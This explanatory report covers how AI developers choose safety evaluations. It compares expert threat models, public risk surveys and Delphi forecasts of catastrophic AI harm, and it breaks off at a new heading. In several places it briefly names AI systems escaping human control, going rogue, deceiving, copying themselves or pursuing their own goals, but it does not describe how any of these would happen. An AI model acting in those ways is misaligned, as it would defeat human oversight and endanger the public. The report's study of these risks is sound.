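# Public Rankings of AI Risks, Expert Threat Models and What Safety Evaluations Should Test

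## Two lists of AI risks and one limited testing budget

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or harmful effects on its users, usually run before the developer releases the model to the public. Testers may ask the model biology questions, give it a practice computer network to break into, or read how it answers a user who talks about suicide. The evaluations a developer runs on a model make up its evaluation suite. Large developers publish the results in a long document called a system card.

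No suite of safety tests covers every harm, and a developer's staff and time are limited, so someone has to decide which harms to test for. Two lists can inform that decision. Specialists in biology, computer security and AI compile one by asking how a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, meaning harm on a very large scale, though sources set the threshold differently. Survey researchers produce the other, a public risk ranking, which orders harms by how many people worry about each, or how much. Engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control rank high on the specialists' list, while public rankings have usually put lost jobs, dependence on AI and false information first.

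### From a threat to a release decision

Biological weapons are the clearest example of how a worry about AI leads to a test and then a decision. Specialists begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree might want to make a known biological weapon. They would have to obtain the agent, produce it and release it, but they lack the practical judgement of an experienced biologist. An AI model that supplied this judgement would remove the main obstacle, so testers can check whether it does.

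The developer then has to set capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or size of a harm, such as filters, access limits or monitoring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in a policy that it first published in 2023 and has revised many times since. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. This type of policy is called a frontier safety framework. In it, a developer publicly states which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common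 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

In an uplift trial, novices attempt a task with the model's help while a comparison group works without it, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. METR describes how Anthropic ran such trials on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how well it answered a public set of biology questions. These tests cover only parts of building a weapon, since it would be irresponsible to ask volunteers to build one. Someone must then judge whether the results on those parts show that the model has the ability the threshold describes.

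In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the model they share could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and computer security. It released Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions, only to people and organisations it had vetted. In November, Anthropic announced the same arrangement for their successors in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

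Crossing a capability threshold therefore changed the terms of the release without stopping it. A capability threshold differs from a release threshold, which is the result or level of risk at which a developer delays, restricts or refuses a release. The release threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model's ability. Under the policy text that METR reproduces, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's releases in 2026 show the difference that safeguards can make. In April, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had risen so much, and gave it to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In June, the company put a model of the same class on general sale. By then it had safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker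 model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

An evaluation whose result can stop or restrict a release is a release-blocking evaluation. Developers run many others whose results they only report.

### What testing costs

Testing competes with model development for people and time. Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, but the company found that this pace forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, adds that one round of tests finished three days late but was better because the teams used the time to improve elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Some tests in that period still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model attempt a problem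 several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic was explaining why it relaxed its own rule, so its account deserves some caution. But it was also admitting flaws in its tests, and it is plausible that a team with a fixed deadline will run each test less well when it has more of them to run.

Expert time is scarcer still. Biology tests need biologists to write the questions and supply the answers that testers compare with the model's. For the threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic describes the relevant human expertise as belonging to a small number of world-leading specialists, giving "hundreds" as an example. Testers who want such a specialist to check a model's work therefore have very few people to recruit from.

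The supply of ordinary technical staff is easier to increase. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. (Alignment is the work of making a model follow its users' intentions and human values.) A developer can therefore enlarge its limited safety budget, but doing so slows work on its next product.

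How much a slower schedule matters depends on the competition. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The example is imperfect because the delay affected training, and no test result or security incident had prompted it. Investors did not seem to mind the delay either, and Nolan noted that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. The disadvantage Amodei had in mind is losing ground to rivals, which would be much the same if a failed test had caused the delay.

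Competition has already changed what happens when a model fails a safety test. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separates the plans it will carry out alone from the safety measures it recommends to the whole industry.

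Restricting a model also burdens its users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block work in virology and toxicology.

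The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of tests that can block a release. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a safe model (an invented but reasonable figure) and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten tests and about 64% with twenty. Real errors are not independent and a developer can repeat a doubtful test, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, the growing risk of false alarms explains why a developer might welcome a new evaluation as a source of information but resist letting it block a release.

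### One company, two lists

Anthropic has published both kinds of list. In its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, released on June 12, 2026, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) and misinformation (Anthropic, 2026). The current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, covers catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not the survey's three most common fears.

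The company acknowledges in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and says that its Usage Policy (the rules on what customers may do with its models) and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. The two lists also partly overlap. Survey respondents mentioned criminal use and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", and the weapons thresholds are meant for a risk close to terrorism.

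The evaluation suite also covers more than the policy does. The September system card reports results in seven areas, and its topics include child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, election integrity and the use of AI agents in influence campaigns. Some of these topics relate to misinformation, but the card has no heading for job loss or dependency. The closest match to job loss is a group of tests of professional work, such as office and legal tasks, which Anthropic puts in the chapter on capabilities, where a high score counts as an achievement.

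Anthropic studies AI's effects on work, the public's leading fear. Its Economic Index uses anonymised records to show what people use Claude for. But this research covers use that is already under way. It isn't part of the testing a new model goes through before launch, and effects on work play no part in the decision to release the model.

### What to measure, how hard, and with what consequence

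Whether that arrangement is a fault depends on which of three questions one is asking: what to measure, how much effort to give each measurement (in staff, expert hours and calendar time), or which results are grounds for delaying a release. Arguments about AI testing often confuse these questions.

The answers can differ. In tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the models had become somewhat worse than their predecessors at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, a harm that matters to the public. Anthropic still released the models. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on the claude.ai website, and left the fix in training to later models. Similarly, in the September suite's tests of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates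 with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets, and went ahead with the launch. The reverse happened in computer security. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, yet Anthropic restricts what every ordinary user of Fable can do because it worries about them.

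Effort is harder to judge from outside. Page counts are a crude measure of it, but in the September system card the chemical and biological evaluations take up about sixteen pages, the mental health evaluations about four and the election integrity ones about two.

The fact that more people fear job loss than any other AI risk is not enough reason to let a job-loss test stop a launch. Employment responds over years to what many companies build and how employers use it, so delaying one model may change very little. Job loss may still deserve serious measurement, because a result that can't stop a release can still inform governments, employers and the developer's next design.

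Three broad positions are open to a developer:

- Follow expert forecasts, because the worst harms are ones that most people have no means of assessing, and a single failure could be irreversible.
- Follow public priorities, because the public will live with the consequences and a company has no mandate to decide for it which harms count.
- Give each list a different job, for instance by letting public concern widen what the developer measures while expert threat models govern what can stop a release.

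The survey gives some support to the first and third of these. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. A developer that defers to expert judgement therefore has to specify which experts it means, because much of the expertise behind the current thresholds comes from within AI companies.

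## How surveys turn public worry into a ranking

Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey, but a different questionnaire might have produced a different order from the same people. Whoever runs a survey decides whom to ask, which harms to list, how to phrase the question and how to score the answers, and each decision can change a harm's rank.

### From a sample to an order

The polling company YouGov did the fieldwork for Anthropic's survey, the Public Record, between November 1 and December 11, 2025, using its online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. It aimed for about 1,000 people aged 16 or over in most states and about 500 in some of the smallest, with quotas for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. This design heavily over-represents small states in the national total, so the analysts weighted the answers, counting each person from an over-represented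 group as less than one respondent and each person from an under-represented group as more than one.

Anthropic reports a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points for all 51,993 respondents. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin on a result near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which gives ±0.4 points for a sample of this size and ±4.9 points for a sample of 400. Weighting widens the ±0.4 figure somewhat. Cognitive dependency (56%) ranked four points above misinformation (52%). That gap is very unlikely to be chance in a sample this large, but a survey of 400 people could not reliably show which came first.

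A large sample does not help if panel members differ from other people in ways that the weights miss. For example, people who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than average. That could matter here, because 54% of those who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use AI.

Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher as worried, so the 64% for job loss includes both people who were somewhat worried and people who chose the highest rating. A majority worried about only the top three harms, but at least a quarter of respondents worried about each of the 20.

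AI "going rogue" came behind those three as well as criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, so it ranked seventh at best. Between a quarter and a half of respondents were at least somewhat worried about it.

A low cut-off favours harms that worry many people mildly. In an invented example, 54% of respondents score job loss 2 and 10% score it 5, while 15% score an AI takeover 2 and 30% score it 5. Everyone else chooses 1. Counting scores of 2 or more puts job loss ahead by 64% to 45%, but averaging the scores puts the takeover ahead by 2.35 to 1.94. Anthropic's percentages show how many people share a worry but not how strongly they feel it.

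### How the question changes the order

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a smaller study that the research group Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The group recruited 403 Americans and explained 16 concerns to them one at a time, in random order, with real examples. Participants rated each concern from 0 to 4, and the researchers ranked the concerns by average score.

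The polling company JL Partners used a third method. Between December 2025 and February 2026, it asked more than 3,000 Americans for their top three concerns. The figures come from *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), an unsigned blog article about the poll, so they are less trustworthy than a pollster's own tables.

News organisations have tried other formats. In April 2026 Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) describes a poll in which people named their single biggest concern. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about each concern separately (GovTech, *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*).

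| Source | What respondents did | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated worry about each of 20 harms | Job loss 64%, cognitive dependency 56%, misinformation 52% |
| Travis M. | Rated concern about each of 16 explained issues | Misinformation, scams and manipulation, authoritarian control |
| *America's AI Fears Exposed* | Chose their top three concerns | Fraud 37%, inaccurate chatbot answers 32%, surveillance 28% |
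| Balara | Said whether AI helps or hurts | Hurts privacy 63%, job creation 56%, national economy 42% |
| RealClearPolling | Named their biggest concern | Electricity costs 29%, blackouts 24%, job loss 21% |
| GovTech | Said whether each issue concerned them | Political chaos 77%, permanent job loss 71%, loss of in-person relationships 66% |

Job loss ranked first only in Anthropic's survey, though it was never far behind in the others that reported it. It came fourth in the Clearer Thinking study. It does not appear among the answers reported from the JL Partners survey, which may not have offered it as an option.

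Some of these differences come from which concerns each survey listed. When people could choose electricity bills and blackouts, both ranked above job loss. Cognitive dependency, second in Anthropic's survey, had no entry of its own among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns. The closest entries were handing more and more control to AI systems, which ranked seventh, and relationships with AI, which ranked fifteenth. Clearer Thinking also left out the environmental effects of data centres and children's access to inappropriate content, both of which Travis M. acknowledges became more prominent during the study.

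A worry's rank also depends on how the pollster divides it into survey items. Superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in every field, ranked thirteenth in the Clearer Thinking study. Respondents who feared losing control of AI could express that fear under superintelligence, handing over control, or autonomous weapons, which ranked sixth. A single item combining the three might have ranked much higher.

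A British survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities shows this effect clearly. In the summer of 2024, it asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Climate change came first, with 58%, and nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction second, with 42%. When the researchers regrouped the same answers into broader categories, war and weapons rose to 75% and overtook environmental problems, at 65%.

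In the same study, about 9% of people named AI as a likely cause of extinction when they answered without a list, whereas about 17% had picked it from a list that YouGov offered in 2023. Climate change rose from 38% with the list to 58% without it. One reason for the rise is that nearly everyone in the later survey filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents chose about two options on average. But more answers per person should have raised the figure for AI too, so they don't explain its lower share. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find the danger plausible when they see it on a list. Alternatively, they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly.

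The polling company Civiqs collected Americans' own explanations of why AI is unsafe while polling more than 10,000 people between April and August 2025. The main reasons, reported in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), were that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation. The word "unsafe" probably leads people to think of faults in the product. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may not think of that as a safety problem.

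Forced choices and ratings also measure different things. Someone who rates 20 harms can say they worry about all of them, but someone who can pick only three has to leave out 17. Anthropic's survey used both formats, and the company warns against comparing them. For example, 48% of respondents chose curing diseases as one of their top three hopes and 64% worried about job loss, but this doesn't show that fear is more common than hope.

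Few of these surveys separate how likely people think a harm is from how bad it would be. Questions about "worry" or "concern" combine both judgments with a third, whether the harm will affect the respondent. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. A question about personal worry could therefore produce a different ranking from one about worry for the country.

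### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies publicly warned about its dangers and called for slower development. Several polls in the following weeks asked Americans directly about the danger to humanity, as some earlier polls had.

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15 and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

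Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In results released on September 30, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the headline figure of 73%. The wording makes a high number more likely, since a person can be concerned about a possible threat while thinking it improbable. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

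In a survey on government priorities by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, October 8, 2026).

Of the autumn polls, the one by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos comes closest to a ranking. News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) gives its dates as October 9–13 and its sample as 2,545 adults. For each of several possible consequences of AI's growth, respondents judged how high the risk was. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), these shares saw a "high risk":

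- AI hacking into secure computer systems, 73%
- the elimination of many jobs, 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62%
- greater economic inequality, 54%
- human extinction, 33%

Chapman University's annual fear survey ranks fears about AI alongside Americans' other fears. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, the first time that AI fears had entered the top ten. AI replacing humans at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) covered the results in October, but Chapman had collected the data in the spring. Fear of AI was therefore already high before the autumn warnings, and the survey can't measure their effect.

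### A new order or more worry

A pollster would have to ask similar samples about the same list of harms before and after September to tell a changed ranking from a general rise in worry. If worry about every harm rose by the same amount, the order would stay the same. The autumn results don't include this comparison, so the evidence has to come from surveys that match imperfectly.

Comparing surveys that use different question formats can exaggerate the growth in public worry about AI. In late 2025, fewer than half of Anthropic's respondents were even somewhat worried about AI going rogue, while 73% of Quinnipiac's were at least somewhat concerned about human survival the following September. But Anthropic's respondents had to flag each harm that concerned them from a list of 20, whereas Quinnipiac asked about this one threat directly. Earlier direct questions had also found high levels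 of concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various earlier polls were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. Compared with that figure, the rise is closer to 13 points, and differences in wording could explain some of it.

General pessimism appears to have changed less. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. This is one of the few questions that the same pollster asked both before and after the warnings, so it deserves more weight than comparisons between different pollsters.

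Polls by Pew Research Center and by the Associated Press and NORC can't show whether the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly rose, fell or stayed the same between them. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and the AP and NORC found 64% in the autumn. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the later poll recorded almost no undecided people. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%.

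Worry about work was growing in 2026 too. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who were also sceptical about its effect on jobs. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had already found that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey is well designed to measure change because it asked the same core questions in February–March and June–July, but both rounds came before the autumn.

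More people probably now take the loss of human control seriously, without ranking it above older worries. Extinction was well below job loss in October. Quinnipiac's respondents feared human misuse more than autonomous agents, which matches the order that Anthropic found a year earlier. This reading is uncertain for two reasons. First, extinction is the most extreme form that a loss of control could take, and a milder item might have scored higher. When people were asked what the government should prioritise, human control scored about as high as jobs. Second, the top item in October, hacking, is ambiguous because a respondent could have pictured either a criminal using AI or an AI agent acting by itself.

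### Whether existential warnings crowd out other worries

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, the autumn warnings could have pushed discrimination or misinformation down the public's ranking even though neither had eased.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with a total of about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All participants then reported how concerned they were about a range of risks.

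Reading the catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without lowering their concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. Because the researchers assigned headlines at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of polls. However, reading a few headlines is a weak substitute for hearing weeks of warnings from the people who run AI companies. Still, large majorities in the October poll saw a high risk of job loss and dependence while extinction was in the news, which fits the finding.

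A survey's format could hide whether one fear displaces another. When a question asks for the top three harms, people can add one to their answer only by dropping another. A surge of concern about extinction would then lower the score for fraud or job loss even if nobody had become less worried about either. Pollsters who want to find out should ask people to rate each harm separately, which avoids this problem.

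Trippenbach and colleagues studied what moves people to act. Before the events of 2026, they tested messages on 1,063 people to find effective ones for campaigns. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This result shows why a high score on a question about survival may not lead to much public pressure, since people can agree that a danger exists without changing what they do.

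### Rankings outside the United States

Most of the detailed rankings come from America, although the leading models are used worldwide. The broadest international evidence is a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which GZERO Media (2026) described in June. Just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". GZERO Media's report came three months before the autumn warnings, so the fear of losing control existed before September and extended beyond America.

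Countries differed more in their general outlook. The United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. Fear of AI taking white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially strong in the richer countries.

AI ranked much lower in an earlier survey. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). As a problem in its own right, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The contrast with 2026 suggests that AI became more prominent within a year, but the 2025 question was about important problems in general, while the 2026 question was about concerns for the next five years. A question about the future favours a technology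 that people expect to grow.

Anthropic plans to extend its survey beyond the United States. Until other countries have comparable lists, a developer that follows public opinion is mostly following Americans, who are among the most pessimistic people surveyed.

### What a test designer can learn from a ranking

A ranking of public fears is too imprecise to set priorities for testing AI models. Marketplace's David Brancaccio, discussing the Chapman results, suggested that such a list could serve as a priority list for people who want to improve the world, but the exact order depends heavily on the questionnaire, and differences between neighbouring places often mean nothing. In the Clearer Thinking study, the top three concerns stood clearly above the bottom twelve, but many of those twelve were too close to separate. Test designers would do better to sort harms into broad bands and to trust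 a place in the top band only when it holds across several survey formats. Job loss meets that standard, as does a cluster of worries about deception, which surveys variously list as misinformation, fraud, scams or political chaos.

Rankings also help identify harms that safety evaluations omit. If half the population worries about a harm that an evaluation suite doesn't test, the omission needs an explanation, though there may be a good one.

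Before building a test, evaluators have to work out what respondents meant. "Misinformation" covers at least two problems. In the JL Partners and Civiqs polls, people complained that chatbots give wrong answers. Clearer Thinking described fake videos and swarms of bots that spread propaganda. A test for the first problem would check the accuracy of a model's ordinary answers, while a test for the second would check whether the model helps someone deceive others. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Open-ended answers and follow-up interviews clarify what respondents meant better than more precise percentages do.

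Worry also doesn't show who is being harmed. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. The people who rely most on AI may be the least worried about depending on it. A developer that wanted to study dependence would therefore need to recruit heavy users rather than people who say they are worried.

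The largest gap in these rankings is severity. In October, twice as many people saw a high risk of widespread job loss as saw a high risk of extinction, but that doesn't mean extinction matters half as much. A count of worried people doesn't measure how many lives a harm would affect or whether society could recover from it. It also doesn't provide a reliable probability, because "high risk" may mean 10% to one respondent and 90% to another.

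Some leading fears can't be assessed by testing a model. Electricity costs, which topped one American poll in early 2026, depend on data centres, power grids and how utilities set their prices. A developer can measure how much power a model uses, but can't predict a household's bill from the model's answers.

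## How experts forecast catastrophic harm from AI

Because there are no accident records for disasters that have never happened, researchers estimate their probability and severity through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting specialists' judgements. The researchers settle the questions, the scale and the method of combining answers beforehand, which makes the result easier to check than a remark in an interview.

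### Three rounds, 24 risks and two scenarios

In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, they see how the group answered and why, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and repeating the questions exposes disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

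Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Almost half worked at universities and only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models, so the panel was largely independent of those companies.

The 24 risks came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They include discrimination, fraud, unemployment, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

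For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Measured in deaths, substantial harm meant 1 to 99, severe harm up to a million, and catastrophic harm more than a million. Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

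The researchers then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated a mean. For example, an expert might give 10 points to negligible, 15 to minor, 25 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The mean severity is 0.10×1 + 0.15×2 + 0.25×3 + 0.30×4 + 0.20×5 = 3.35, and the expert's probability of catastrophe is 20%. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

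| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

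The five risks have nearly the same mean severity but differ more in their probability of catastrophe. False information's mean severity is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities, but its probability of catastrophe is little more than half as high. The means don't reflect this difference because they treat every step on the scale as equal, even though the step from substantial to severe covers everything from a hundred deaths to a million. The probabilities are therefore more useful to a developer worried about irreversible failures.

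"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or a model with the wrong goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to attack others. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under either, so the two percentages can't be added.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Every risk still had at least a 5% chance. The risks that started highest tended to fall furthest, but they also had the most room to fall, so they aren't necessarily the easiest to reduce. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, and experts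 may have imagined quite different policies.

The panel also rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models.

### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The scale for catastrophic harm covered ten areas. A harm could qualify by causing, for example, a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a collapse of infrastructure across several countries or a global collapse of democracy. Treating $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, which few people would accept. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

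The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. Trial participants objected that this was too low, and some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fall into any level.

The money threshold could account for much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. An expert might expect a very expensive cyberattack but think a million deaths far less likely. The study didn't collect separate probabilities for deaths and financial damage, so its results don't show how much of the 21% reflects the risk of deaths.

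Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Nobody can yet check this for AI catastrophes. The intervals in the table reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, so a thousand experts with the same mistaken belief would produce a very narrow interval.

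The researchers also argue that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That argument depends on the estimates being roughly accurate as well as sincere. It still has some force, because even a risk several times lower could be alarming, but the study alone can't show that AI has exceeded a regulator's limit.

Readers also can't combine the 18 risks into one forecast. The researchers never asked for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur, and the categories overlap, so one disaster could fall under several of them. Treating the risks as independent, with exactly a 10% chance each, would ignore that overlap and give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

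### The gap with forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Participants forecast the answers to many questions, explain their reasoning and later receive scores for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions about world events). Saeri and colleagues report that participants in such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 to 2,000 times as high.

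The tournament question, though, concerned roughly 800 million deaths, while the Delphi threshold was one million. How much this matters depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier. If a disaster 800 times as deadly is 800 times as rare, the Delphi figure of 21.5% shrinks to about 0.03%, well inside the tournaments' range. If it is only about 28 times as rare (the square root of 800), the figure shrinks to about 0.8%, roughly double the top of the range. Nobody knows the right rule for AI, but under either assumption the difference in thresholds explains most of the gap.

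The Delphi threshold also included financial losses, which makes it still easier to reach. But the Delphi figure of 21.5% covers a single category of risk, while the tournament figures cover AI as a whole. The 2022 forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, with or without AI. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that one would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, or about 1.5% over five years at a constant rate. The Delphi panel gave 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, with a death threshold ten times as high. The thresholds can't explain this gap, because a higher threshold should make the estimate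 lower. The panel's category was much broader than epidemics, so the two results don't contradict each other, and the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic.

The method of averaging also matters. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the biosecurity researchers report medians, or the middle answer. If eight of ten experts give a catastrophe a 3% chance and two give it 90%, the mean is 20.4% but the median is 3%. A small, very worried minority can therefore account for a high mean. The choice of participants may also raise the mean, because some Delphi experts nominated themselves and all the Delphi experts rated subjects they specialised in, about which they may be unusually concerned.

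### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of harm

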